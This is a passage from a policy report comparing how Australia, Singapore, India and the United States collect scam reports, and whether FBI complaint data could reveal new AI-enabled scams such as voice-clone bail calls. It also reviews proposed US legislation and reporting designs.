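GAO has presented Australia as an example for the United States. In testimony to Congress, Bagdoyan cited the Australian government's claim that the Centre's work had reduced reported losses by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023. The Centre deserves little credit for that fall, because it did not exist for the first half of 2023 and was new for the second half.

| Year | Combined reported losses (A$) |
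|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 billion |
| 2022 | 3.1 billion |
| 2023 | 2.7 billion |
| 2024 | 2.0 billion |
| 2025 | 2.2 billion |

The result for 2024, the Centre's first full calendar year, is better evidence. Losses fell by 25.9% and reports by 17.8%, according to *NASC*, a summary by the finance industry body AFIA. But telecoms companies had been blocking scam calls under an industry code since 2020, and banks were adding their own checks, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the Centre.

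Losses then rose by 7.8% in 2025, even though the Centre did more that year. It had over 7,500 scam web addresses removed, at least 30% more than in 2024, and referred over four times as many phone numbers and text-message sender names to telecoms companies. Some of the rise may be due to a change in which banks contribute data to AFCX, which no longer discloses their names. If a large bank joined during the year, reported losses would have gone up without any new scams.

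A victimisation survey avoids that problem. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. This makes it more likely that scams really became less common, but it doesn't show why, and total losses can rise even when there are fewer victims.

The Centre estimates that removing scam websites in 2025 prevented A$89.4 million in losses, only about 4% of the losses reported that year. The estimate assumes that each site would have cost Australians the average amount reported for such sites. It leaves out the benefits of warnings, blocked phone numbers and information sharing, so the Centre's full effect could be larger.

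Comparison with other countries provides some evidence that the Centre has helped limit losses. Losses reported to the FTC rose by 25% in 2025, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), and British losses to APP fraud rose by 19%, both much faster than Australia's. Singapore's losses fell. But these figures measure different things, and three other countries are weak evidence of what would have happened in Australia without the Centre.

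The Centre probably helped to reduce losses after 2023, but nobody has measured by how much. Consumer advocates are more critical, and Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* argues that the 2025 figures show industry needs to invest far more.

### The duties that start in 2027

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a law passed in February 2025, can't explain any of these results, because most of its duties start on 31 March 2027. From then on, banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms must prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Companies that break the rules will face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue them for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), an Australian law firm.

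The main change for victims may be having a single place to take a dispute. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free service, will handle complaints against all three industries. Someone who saw a deepfake advertisement on a social network and then paid through her bank could complain about both companies to the same body, which American victims cannot do.

The government has also proposed that victims with verified losses below A$3,000 get their money back automatically, without a full investigation. The mother's loss would be well over that limit, but the median loss reported to Scamwatch in 2025 was A$400, so the proposal would cover most people who lose money. American data suggest that victims of small scams are the least likely to report them, and automatic refunds would give them a reason to.

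### Singapore: police and banks in one operation

In Singapore, victims report scams to the police, whose Anti-Scam Command works directly with banks. GXS Bank has had staff at the command since March 2025, according to scam.sg's *Mid-Year Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, an unofficial summary of police figures. In July 2026 the police set up a Cyber Command to bring together their work on scams and cybercrime.

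This arrangement is designed for speed. In the first half of 2026, police froze S$97.7 million in scammers' accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). This was about 24% of the S$410.6 million reported lost in that period. In the United States, the FBI's Kill Chain froze money equal to about 3% of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the FBI's losses include many crimes other than scams, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Singapore freezes a much larger share of the money. The Singapore police call these sums "recovered", but they explain in a footnote that they have frozen the money and not necessarily returned it.

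The police also share information with banks. In a recent trial, they gave selected banks the numbers and holders' names of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. A bill before Singapore's parliament would give this kind of sharing a firmer legal basis and extend it to telecoms companies and online platforms. US banks, by contrast, cannot search the suspicious activity reports that other banks file.

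The police and banks also look for people who don't yet know they are victims. In three operations in the first half of 2026, they sent text messages to more than 9,180 people, and the police estimate that this prevented losses of over S$99.5 million. If a victim refuses to believe the warnings, the police can order her bank to restrict her account. They used this power 18 times in its first year.

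ScamShield, a government service, works at an earlier stage by letting anyone who gets a suspicious call or message check it in an app or through a 24-hour helpline, 1799. About 84% of callers want to know whether something is a scam. Users have made 2.88 million checks and 1.04 million reports in the app, far more than the 16,821 scam cases that police recorded in the first half of 2026. If the mother had called such a line before she went to the bank, somebody might have told her to phone her son first.

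### How reliable is Singapore's improvement?

Singapore's police publish scam figures twice a year, and the latest show cases down by 14.4% and losses down by 17.9% compared with the first half of 2025. In the new brief, the police raised their figure for losses in the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million (Singapore Police Force, 2025) to S$500.2 million, so the fall in losses may shrink if they later raise the 2026 figure too. Comparing the first published figure for each year gives a fall of 10%, which will be the better estimate if the two revisions are proportionally similar.

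The brief is unusually detailed about platforms, but it has no category for AI. It reports that scammers made contact through Facebook, WhatsApp or Instagram in 34.1% of cases, and that cases on the marketplace Carousell rose by 17.1%. The scam type closest to the bail call is probably the "fake friend call", in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim knows. Those cases fell from 1,052 to 353, but the brief doesn't count cloned voices separately, so scammers could have switched to voice clones in many of the remaining cases without changing the published figures.

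### India: a phone call that can stop the money

In India, reporting online financial fraud also starts the request to freeze the money. A victim calls 1930, a national helpline, or uses the government's cybercrime website. The operator enters the payment details into a system that connects the police with banks and payment companies. The victim's bank traces the payment, and the bank that received it can put a hold on whatever remains. If the money has been moved to another bank, the system alerts that bank.

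This resembles the FBI's Kill Chain but starts with a phone call and is meant for ordinary losses as well as large ones. Returning frozen money to the victim is a separate legal step.

### The four systems compared

| Country | Where does the victim go? | How are police and banks connected? | Is AI recorded? | What is published, and how often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Report Fraud, and her bank for a refund | Banks handle refund claims; all police forces can analyse Report Fraud's data | No published count | Refund data every quarter; the banks' fraud figures every six months |
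| Australia | Scamwatch, ReportCyber for the police, and her bank | The National Anti-Scam Centre combines their data and shares warnings | No category in the annual tables | Combined losses every year; Scamwatch figures online |
| Singapore | The police, or ScamShield to check a suspicion | Bank staff work at the police command, and police share lists of scam accounts | No category in the police brief | Cases, losses and platforms every six months |
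| India | The 1930 helpline or the cybercrime website | A shared system sends payment details to banks, which can hold the money | Unclear | Totals in ministers' answers to Parliament, at no fixed interval |

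## Could the existing data reveal a new kind of misuse early?

The existing data would probably reveal a new AI-enabled scam early if it deceived more than 10,000 people a month, or if its victims could recognise the fake and describe it in their complaints. A smaller scam that victims mistake for a familiar one could go unnoticed for months. The FBI's past warnings fit this pattern. Complaints led the FBI to warn about deepfake job applicants and fake sexual images, but it first dated one campaign of AI-generated voice messages to April 2025 and only later traced the campaign back to 2023.

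### What an analyst would need

To notice emerging misuse, an analyst needs enough reports for a rise to be visible and a reliable baseline for how many such reports normally arrive. The labels on those reports must separate the new method from older ones, or the new cases will be counted with the old ones. The reports also have to reach her while the scam is still spreading, and someone must be assigned to search the data for new methods.

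| Requirement | Complaints to IC3 and the FTC | Bank reports to FinCEN | AI companies' records | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough reports | Yes, for large scams | Yes, but banks need not report many small losses | Sometimes, but only about the company's own users | No, about 100 scam incidents a year |
| A fine enough label | No, IC3 has one label for every use of AI | No, one search term covers every kind of deepfake | Yes, the company can read what users typed | Yes, editors describe each method |
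| A stable baseline | Not yet, IC3 has published one year of AI counts | Unclear, FinCEN has published no count | Unclear, outsiders can't check | No, it depends on news coverage and where editors search |
| Speed | Complaints can arrive within hours, but annual figures take up to 15 months | Banks have 30 or 60 days to file | Immediate | From days to years |
| Someone whose job is to look | Partly, FBI analysts track trends in general | Partly, FinCEN studies selected crimes | Only if the company chooses | Partly, editors look for incidents but have no duty to warn |

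AI companies have the most detailed data and get it soonest, but each sees only the scammers who use its product. Payment companies can be just as quick, as Coinbase was with the fake Musk livestream, though that was a familiar kind of scam.

Complaints are the most promising public source because so many people file them and they cover scams run with any company's software. The FBI says complaints are most useful "in the aggregate", when it can connect cases and track threats. Whether complaints would reveal a new method depends largely on how analysts sort them.

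### A new scam with 2,000 victims a month

Suppose a new kind of voice-clone scam takes money from 2,000 Americans a month, all of whom suspect AI. On the earlier estimates from Gallup's survey, 7% of them, or 140 people, would report it to federal law enforcement. About 18% of those complaints, or about 25 a month, would get the AI label. The lower estimate of how many victims report gives the same figure, because it implies fewer complaints but a larger share with the label.

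IC3 labelled an average of 1,864 complaints a month in 2025. Even if nothing changes, the number will differ from month to month by chance. When complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the typical variation, or standard deviation, is the square root of the average:

√1,864 ≈ 43

A rise of 25 is well within that range, so an analyst watching the total would have no reason to notice it. A rise of three standard deviations, which chance alone seldom produces, would take about 130 extra complaints. At one label for every 80 scams, that means more than 10,000 victims a month.

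The scam would be easier to see within a single crime type. Family-emergency calls belong to the FBI's Confidence/Romance category, which had 626 AI-labelled complaints in 2025. That is about 52 a month, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 52). An extra 25 complaints would raise the monthly figure to 77, about three and a half standard deviations above normal, which is just enough to stand out.

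That result depends on analysts putting all 25 complaints in the same category. About 40% of AI-labelled complaints in the 2025 tables have no listed crime type. If the same share of the new complaints had none, only 15 would remain in the category, and the rise would be about two standard deviations. An analyst who checked all 26 crime types every month and investigated every rise of that size should expect about seven false alarms a year, and she might well dismiss this rise as another.

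### Counting the story instead of the software

A category for the caller's story could work much better than the AI label. The FBI received 357 complaints about "emergency scams" in 2024, according to the news story *Crims using social media images in virtual kidnapping scams*. That is about 30 a month, plus or minus between 5 and 6 by chance.

If the new callers told a story about a relative in trouble, all 140 complaints could go into this category, whether or not the victims mentioned AI. On the lower estimate of reporting, there would be about 60, which would still triple the monthly count. An analyst would almost certainly notice that emergency scams had increased, but she would have to read the complaints to find out what the callers were doing differently.

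The FBI can count complaints in this much detail. Its *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) groups nearly 61,000 complaints of government impersonation by the story the scammers told. Scammers who claimed that a passport, driving licence or professional licence was about to expire accounted for 496 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, or only 26 a month, about as many as the labelled complaints in the example. The FBI also counted 3,322 complaints about scammers who threatened doctors and other medical practitioners over their licences.

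These figures came out within seven weeks of the end of the period, much faster than the annual report. But the warning updated one from March 2022, so the FBI already knew the general scheme. Counting complaints about expiring licences is much easier than noticing a new scam story among thousands of other complaints.

### Growth, clusters and a change of name

The square-root rule gives the smallest variation an analyst should expect. Real complaints vary more, partly because their numbers grow. Total complaints in the Confidence/Romance category rose by 29% in 2025. If the AI-labelled ones grew at the same rate the next year, their monthly average would rise from 52 to about 67 without any new scam. That would look like an excess of two standard deviations over the old average. An analyst can allow for a trend, but one year of AI counts isn't enough to estimate it.

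Complaints also come in clusters. One call centre may phone hundreds of people in a week, and a television story on cloned voices may prompt people to report calls from months earlier. Some victims file twice. If clustering raised the normal variation from 7 to 14, an extra 25 complaints would no longer be unusual.

Some changes are too large to be chance but still hard to explain. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, nearly 17 times as many, while phishing complaints overall fell by 36%. Scammers may have begun targeting older people more, but the jump could also come from a change in who files complaints or how analysts classify them. An automatic alarm would go off in either case.

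The name of the technology is also changing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

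The FBI has started using the new term, "superintelligence". *Investment Fraud Scheme Involving Cryptocurrency and Travel to Europe* (2026), an FBI warning published on 1 December, describes fake company websites with "Superintelligence-generated biographies". Most victims will probably keep writing "AI", but some may copy the official term. The FBI defines its AI descriptor as a reference to artificial intelligence, so analysts will have to decide whether complaints about "superintelligence" count. If they apply the label inconsistently, the number of complaints recorded as AI-related could fall even if scammers' behavior doesn't change.

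### A ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but many cases go unreported, and regulators may not know how many people took each drug. One of their tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share among reports about all other drugs.

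The same calculation works for complaints, with crime types in place of drugs and a reference to AI in place of a side effect. These are the FBI's figures for investment fraud in 2025:

| | With the AI label | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment complaints | a = 4,356 | b = 68,628 | 72,984 |
| All other complaints | c = 18,008 | d = 917,605 | 935,613 |

The formula is:

Proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

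About 6.0% of investment complaints have the AI label, compared with 1.9% of all others, a ratio of 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that investment victims mention AI no more often than other victims. Leaving out complaints without a listed crime type lowers the share among other complaints to 1.3% and raises the ratio to 4.5. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

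The ratio is a better alarm than a simple count because it doesn't require knowing how many scams took place and is less affected by general growth in complaints. If complaints of every kind double and people mention AI as often as before, both shares stay the same.

But the ratio is based on what people report, so 3.1 doesn't mean that investment scammers use AI three times as often as other criminals. Some scams advertise AI trading bots that don't exist, and people who lose a lot may write longer accounts, which are more likely to mention AI. Both could raise the ratio. A high ratio also doesn't mean that the method is new. An analyst looking for emerging misuse would need to see the ratio change, which a single year of figures can't show.

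Whether the invented voice scam set off the alarm would depend on how the analyst treated thousands of complaints that have no crime type and are unexplained in the FBI's tables. With those complaints included, the ratio for Confidence/Romance was 1.2 in 2025 and would rise to about 1.7 in a month with the new scam, which is below the usual threshold. Without them, it would rise from 1.6 to 2.2, which is above the threshold.

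An investigator with access to victims' written accounts could use the ratio more precisely. She could calculate, for example, how much more often complaints about emergency scams mention a live video call than other complaints do. If that ratio jumped from one month to the next, it would point to a change in the scammers' method, even if no victim had written the word "AI". The public can't make this calculation because it sees only the totals.

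### When did the FBI warn the public?

The FBI's own warnings show how quickly it has noticed new uses of AI in practice. The table covers five of them.

| Date of warning | Method | Earliest cases, according to the FBI | Did complaints prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Deepfakes used to apply for remote jobs | No date given | Yes |
| June 2023 | Fake sexual images used for extortion | A rise by April 2023 | Yes, victims' reports did |
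| December 2024 | Fraud using AI text, images, audio and video | No date given | Unknown |
| May 2025 | AI voice messages from supposed senior officials | April 2025, later changed to 2023 | Unknown |
| December 2025 | Altered "proof-of-life" photos in fake kidnappings | No date given | Unknown |

The FBI often doesn't explain what led to a warning. In those cases, complaints may have played a part, but the FBI also learns of crimes from its field offices, other agencies and companies.

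#### Generative AI fraud, December 2024

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists methods, from creating fictitious social media profiles to cloning voices to get into bank accounts, but gives no complaint numbers. The FBI had warned about at least one of these methods, fake sexual images, 18 months earlier.

FinCEN had issued its deepfake alert to banks three weeks earlier. The bank reports that prompted it increased throughout 2023 and 2024, according to FEDagent's *Federal Government Warns AI Being Used to Create Deepfakes for Financial Schemes*. Those reports revealed a new use of AI, but the alert came perhaps a year or more after the increase began. The FBI's list was useful public education, but it came too late to give early warning of most of the methods it described.

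#### Impersonated officials, May 2025

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that somebody had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were also current or former officials. Going by those dates, the warning came at most about six weeks after the messages began.

Seven months later, in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI revised the starting date to at least 2023, which means the public warning had come at least 16 months after the first known cases. Investigators often find the earliest cases only after they know what to look for, so a delay measured from the date in a first warning will tend to be too short.

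Complaint data were poorly suited to finding this campaign. The impostors usually moved the conversation to an encrypted app such as Signal, where they might discuss trade policy or offer a meeting with the president. Some asked for a wire transfer, but others wanted a copy of a passport, an introduction to a colleague or a code that would give them the target's contact list. Someone who had lost no money might not think to report it to IC3, and the FBI told targets to contact their own security officials as well. The FBI did not immediately respond when asked how many people had received the messages, according to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*.

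#### Altered proof-of-life photos, December 2025

In a virtual kidnapping, a criminal claims to be holding someone who is in fact safe. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warned that criminals were altering pictures from social media and sending relatives the resulting photo or video as "proof". The fakes might leave out a tattoo or get the body's proportions wrong. Some criminals set the images to disappear before the family could study them.

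The warning never mentions AI, although the FBI's annual report lists it as further reading in the chapter on AI. If a victim copied the warning's language and reported an "altered photo", the complaint would not meet the definition of the AI descriptor. The FBI also asks victims to submit the photos to IC3, but IC3's form accepts no attachments. A victim who followed this advice could leave analysts with neither a picture nor a reference to AI.

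#### Two warnings that did begin with victims

Complaints worked better in the two earlier cases. The FBI's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* opens by reporting an increase in complaints about applicants who used deepfakes and stolen personal information. Some of the jobs included access to customers' data or company databases.

A year later, the FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* reported that more sextortion victims were describing fake images made from their social media posts. The FBI had observed the increase by April 2023 and published the warning in June, about two months later.

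In both cases, the target had a good chance of recognising the fake. An interviewer could see that an applicant's lips didn't match his words, a sign the FBI describes in its annual report. The woman in a fake nude knew she had never posed for it. A parent who hears a cloned voice, or a man whose online girlfriend is a chatbot, has much less evidence of a fake. Voice software and language models have also improved greatly since 2023, so victims probably notice a smaller share of fakes now. The two successes, from 2022 and 2023, are therefore weak evidence that complaints would reveal the next method as quickly.

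AI can also make an old scam more convincing without changing its basic story, so the change is easier to miss. In April 2025, the FBI first warned about scammers posing as IC3. It updated that warning in July 2026 to include the scammers' use of AI-generated videos, but doesn't say when the videos first appeared.

Some scams take a long time to discover. The criminals in the December 2026 warning pose as European venture capitalists and may negotiate with a start-up for months before they steal its cryptocurrency. Even if the first victims reported the theft the same day, the scheme could already have been running for months. The FBI calls the scheme "emerging" but gives no start date or number of complaints.

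### Why new ransomware is easier to find

IC3 is much better at finding new ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025 it identified 63 new variants from only about 3,600 ransomware complaints.

An analyst can identify an unfamiliar ransomware variant without waiting for complaints to increase. Ransomware often leaves a ransom note, a distinctive file extension or the name of the group responsible, and one complaint containing an unknown name may be enough to start an inquiry. The victims are also often companies, whose technical staff can preserve and describe the evidence.

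A voice clone usually leaves the victim with no evidence of which software made it. Callers using different software can sound equally convincing, and a single program can produce thousands of voices. Analysts therefore have to rely on indirect clues that several victims might share, such as a phrase in the script, a phone number or a bank account.

### Operation Level Up

Operation Level Up, the FBI's search for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, shows what the bureau can do with complaints when it already knows the scam. The FBI's San Diego and Phoenix offices began the operation together in January 2024, with support from the Secret Service. Agents phone the victims they find.

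Complaints alone can't identify victims who still believe in their investments, since these victims have no reason to complain. The FBI says it uses complaint data but describes its methods only as "sophisticated techniques", according to Texas Border Business. One possible approach is to look for other people who paid into a cryptocurrency wallet that a victim has reported, because many cryptocurrency transactions are publicly visible.

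The operation had notified almost 9,000 people by April 2026 and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. For the 3,780 people notified in 2025, the FBI estimated savings of $226 million, or about $60,000 per person. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention.

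The savings are uncertain because nobody can know how much more each person would have sent. Without the call, some might have run out of money or become suspicious. But most of the people called hadn't known about the fraud, so many would probably have kept paying.

The operation found victims early, but it did not discover a new kind of fraud. IC3 had already received 69,468 complaints tied to cryptocurrency in 2023, the year before the operation began, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*. Agents also didn't need to know whether a chatbot had written the scammers' messages, because they could follow the payments.

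The same approach would be much harder to use against the bail call. Cryptocurrency investment scams often last for months, which gives agents time to find a victim before she sends her last payment. The mother in the invented case wired $9,000 at 1 p.m. and knew by 3 p.m. the call was a fraud. Her complaint could still help the FBI or a bank find other people who had paid into the same account, but most of them would probably have discovered the fraud by then too.

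## What reporting infrastructure is missing, and what has been proposed?

A bill in Congress would give scam victims a single federal website for reports but would not require the site to ask about AI. The Trump administration has opened a centre that uses victims' reports to trace stolen money, mainly cryptocurrency. Nobody appears to have a developed plan for getting a victim's recording to the company whose software generated the voice on it.

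### One place to report

The most developed plan for a single place to report scams is the *ReportScams.gov Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, introduced it on 15 June 2026. According to a summary from Senator Hassan's office, *ReportScams.gov Act*, the victim of a tax scam can currently report it to the FBI, the FTC, the Internal Revenue Service or a Treasury inspector general.

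The *ReportScams.gov Act* would give a committee of federal agencies a year to open the site. The site would forward each report to the relevant federal agencies and to the state police where the victim lives. The victim would get a copy of the report, a tracking number, a list of the agencies that received it, and an estimate of which ones would contact them. IC3, by contrast, tells complainants not to expect updates.

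*Senators Hassan, Scott Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish ReportScams.Gov*, from Senator Hassan's office, lists the Bipartisan Policy Center's advocacy arm and the North American chapter of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance among the bill's supporters. The Alliance argues that victims often don't report scams because they can't find an obvious place to do so. Gallup's survey partly supports this, but more of the victims who didn't report doubted that reporting would get their money back, and a new website alone won't change that.

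The bill would cover the $9,000 bail call because it defines scams to include payments that victims make themselves. But the money could be gone if the mother filled in the site's form and waited, because the site would send her report to government agencies, not to her bank, and the bill sets no deadline in hours. The site could reduce that risk by telling her to call her bank first and by sending the wire details straight to IC3's Recovery Asset Team.

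The agencies could share a form even though their legal powers differ, which the FBI told GAO makes a common definition difficult. The FTC could use the mother's report in a civil case and the FBI could use it in a criminal one. Every agency would receive the same tracking number, so analysts could also count her loss only once.

The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee and does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The FBI has put off its own work on consistent complaint data while it waits for such legislation, so if the bill stalls, victims could be left without either the legislation or the FBI's work.

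### The other bills and the executive order

Several other measures deal with scams but would do less to improve reporting. Members of both parties introduced the *National Strategy for Combating Scams Act of 2025* in the House in December 2025, and there is a Senate version, *S. 3355* (2025). According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, an FBI-led group would have two years to publish a strategy that would recommend more consistent complaint reporting. The Stop SCAMS Act is closer to GAO's recommendations. It would require a single definition, consistent data and public annual estimates, according to PolicySoup's *Stop SCAMS Act*.

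The TRAPS Act would set up a task force under the Treasury secretary, with members from banks, technology companies and victims' groups. In *Taking on Cyber Scams*, CSIS considers it a possible first step towards coordination. The SCAM Act, which targets criminal compounds abroad, has advanced furthest in Congress. Senator Cornyn's office reported that it passed the Senate in December 2025 (*Cornyn, Shaheen Bill to Counter Foreign Cyber Scams Passes Senate*, 2025).

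President Trump's executive order of 6 March 2026, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), is already in force. It told officials to write an action plan against foreign crime groups and to create a unit that coordinates federal work against them. It also asked the attorney general to recommend, within 90 days, a programme for returning seized money to victims. Such a programme could help the mother only if the government seized money from the group that took hers and could connect her payment to it.

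| Measure | Effect on reporting | Latest known stage | Would it cover the bail call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReportScams.gov Act | One website, tracking numbers and an annual public report | Senate committee | Yes |
| National Strategy for Combating Scams Act | Recommendations for consistent complaint reporting | Committees in both chambers | Only through a later strategy |
| Stop SCAMS Act | One definition, consistent data and annual estimates | House committees | Yes, in the statistics |
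| SCAM Act | Little direct effect | Passed the Senate | Only if the caller worked for a foreign compound |
| Executive order | Better sharing between agencies | In force | Only if a foreign group was responsible |

Neither the order nor the ReportScams.gov Act's requirements for the website and annual report mention AI. The agencies designing the website could still add a question about AI without a new law, because the bill sets only minimum requirements for the site.

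### A common field for AI

One label now has to cover both a victim's guess and a proven fact. Drug regulators avoid this problem by separating the report from the assessment. A patient or doctor can report a suspected side effect without proving the drug caused it. An assessor can then grade the link on a scale used by the World Health Organization, from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with further categories for cases that lack information.

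A field for AI could work in the same way.

| Status | Who records it | What it would take in a voice-clone case |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | The victim | She heard her son's voice while he was at work |
| Supported | An investigator | Police find recordings of the son and voice-cloning software on the caller's laptop |
| Confirmed | A forensic examiner or an AI company | Someone matches the victim's recording to a file made with AI |
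| Ruled out | An investigator or examiner | The caller turns out to be a human mimic |

A second question would cover what the AI did. The options could be a copied voice, a fake video or image, written messages, a forged identity document, or an "AI" product the scammer was selling. The answers would separate cloned voices from fictitious trading bots, which the FBI's current label cannot do.

The FBI's objection to asking victims about AI is reasonable, since victims mostly chose the wrong crime type when IC3 gave them a menu. The question would also prompt more people to mention AI, so the count of complaints mentioning it would jump in the first year even if scammers didn't change their methods. The FBI could measure that jump by keeping its old label in use for a year alongside the new field. Wrong answers would mislead readers less if the published tables labeled all the answers as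 victims' suspicions.

Examiners could also test how often victims are right when they suspect a cloned voice. If they analysed 200 recordings from such victims and found that 120 were clones, suspicion would be correct in about 60% of such cases, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. Victims who have recordings may not be typical, and forensic tools make mistakes, but nobody can work out how many suspected cases involve cloning without a test of this kind.

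### A feed from banks

Banks hear about far more scams than the police do. Bera (2025), in *A Pervasive Threat*, analysed a survey of 3,812 US adults for the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. About 77% of people who lost money from an account to fraud or a scam told their bank or the company involved, and 8% told the police. Gallup's figure for banks was lower, at 55%, probably because the Aspen survey includes thefts from accounts, which people have a clear reason to report to a bank. The Aspen report's funders include JPMorganChase, Zelle and Amazon.

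In *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses*, Pape (2026) calls banks and payment apps the country's de facto system for reporting scams. That description is fair, although many of the scams that are never reported to a federal agency aren't reported to a bank either.

Bera recommends using companies' transaction data to show where the money went, how it was sent and how much people lost. Each day, banks could send the agencies that look for patterns a short record of every payment that a customer reported as a scam, with the receiving account, the amount, the time and a code for the scammer's story. If five banks named the same account in one afternoon, an analyst could see the connection before any of the banks had to file a suspicious activity report.

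In June 2026 FinCEN clarified what banks may share with each other to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection from lawsuits into law. Otherwise, a bank that fears being sued may not share its suspicions. In November FinCEN also brought banks, cryptocurrency firms and law enforcement together to discuss the finances of scam centres, Newsroom America reported.

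FinCEN's study of cryptocurrency investment scams drew on reports from about 1,300 institutions, which typically saw only one phase of each scam, according to *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026). The number of reports grew by nearly 11% a month, a rate that would more than triple it in a year, though some of that growth may have come from banks learning to use FinCEN's search term. The study did not come out until eight or nine months after its data ended in December 2025.

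A daily feed would be hardest for small banks, which may have one person handling every kind of fraud. Regulators could reduce the burden by asking only about payments that customers have already reported, and by letting small banks' payment processors send the data. If a victim mistypes an account number, a stranger's account could end up on a list of suspected scammers, so the system would also need a quick way to challenge an entry.

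### The Threat Disruption Center

In November 2026 the administration announced the Threat Disruption Center, which grew out of the executive order. It brings together more than 30 federal agencies and more than 440 state and local partners, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026). The government is paying TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, about $95 million for technical support. TRM's chief executive says the centre is looking at using AI to sort victims' reports in near real time and find cases where quick action could return the money.

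The centre is the closest thing the United States has to a team that searches complaints for patterns as they arrive. It also gives companies that work with victims a direct channel to investigators. It has moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and identified 101 new fraud networks, according to TRM's figures in Greig (2026), *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*. Those figures don't show how much money victims recovered or how many of the networks used AI.

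The centre's published results are much more relevant to cryptocurrency scams than to the bail call. The centre has added over 6,600 scam-linked wallet addresses to a screening network, but the mother's money went to an ordinary bank account. The contract also lasts only one year, and the government awarded it without competitive bidding. TRM's rival Chainalysis sued over the award, and a court dismissed the lawsuit in September.

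### From the recording to the company

Winters proposed that platforms used to make or spread scams offer one-click reporting to the authorities. A victim who saw a deepfake advertisement could then report it without searching for the right agency. This remains a consumer group's recommendation. Senator Hassan has opened an inquiry into the role of voice-cloning companies, but the ReportScams.gov Act does not require those companies to check a victim's recording.

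One-click reporting would do little for a victim who doesn't know which company's tool generated the voice. A shared lookup service might help. The victim would upload the recording once, and the service would pass it to participating voice companies, which would search for a match among the audio they had generated. StopNCII already sends fingerprints of intimate images to several platforms in a similar way.

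Matching a phone call would be harder than matching a picture, because phone lines compress sound and the scammer may talk over the clone. Companies would also have to keep some record of what their customers generate, including private letters that honest customers use the software to read aloud. They could reduce the intrusion by storing fingerprints of the audio for a limited time. A search that found nothing wouldn't prove that the voice was human, since the scammer might have used open-source software.

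If anyone could upload a clip to the service and see the result, scammers could test whether their clones were traceable before using them. The companies should therefore send matches to investigators, who could tell the victim whether the search had helped.

### What fraud reporting can borrow from aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that could punish them. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, remove names before sharing reports and warn the industry about urgent hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes.

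Victims of fraud sometimes need protection of this kind, like the woman in Gallup's survey who feared charges over a fake secret-shopper job. A promise not to prosecute people who were tricked into forwarding money, if they report it, could encourage some of them to come forward. Investigators would still have to separate them from willing accomplices, who would have an incentive to claim they had been tricked. Blame is a more common problem. In the Aspen survey, Bera found that 14% of people who reported a loss to an institution felt blamed for it. The figure was 23% in households with incomes under $50,000 and 7% in those with $100,000 or more.

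In the United States, patients and doctors can report drug side effects voluntarily, but manufacturers must report serious, unexpected ones to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of learning of them. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has similarly proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports of AI incidents. A public channel could take reports from people harmed by voice clones, if its reporting threshold were lower than those in California's and New York's laws.

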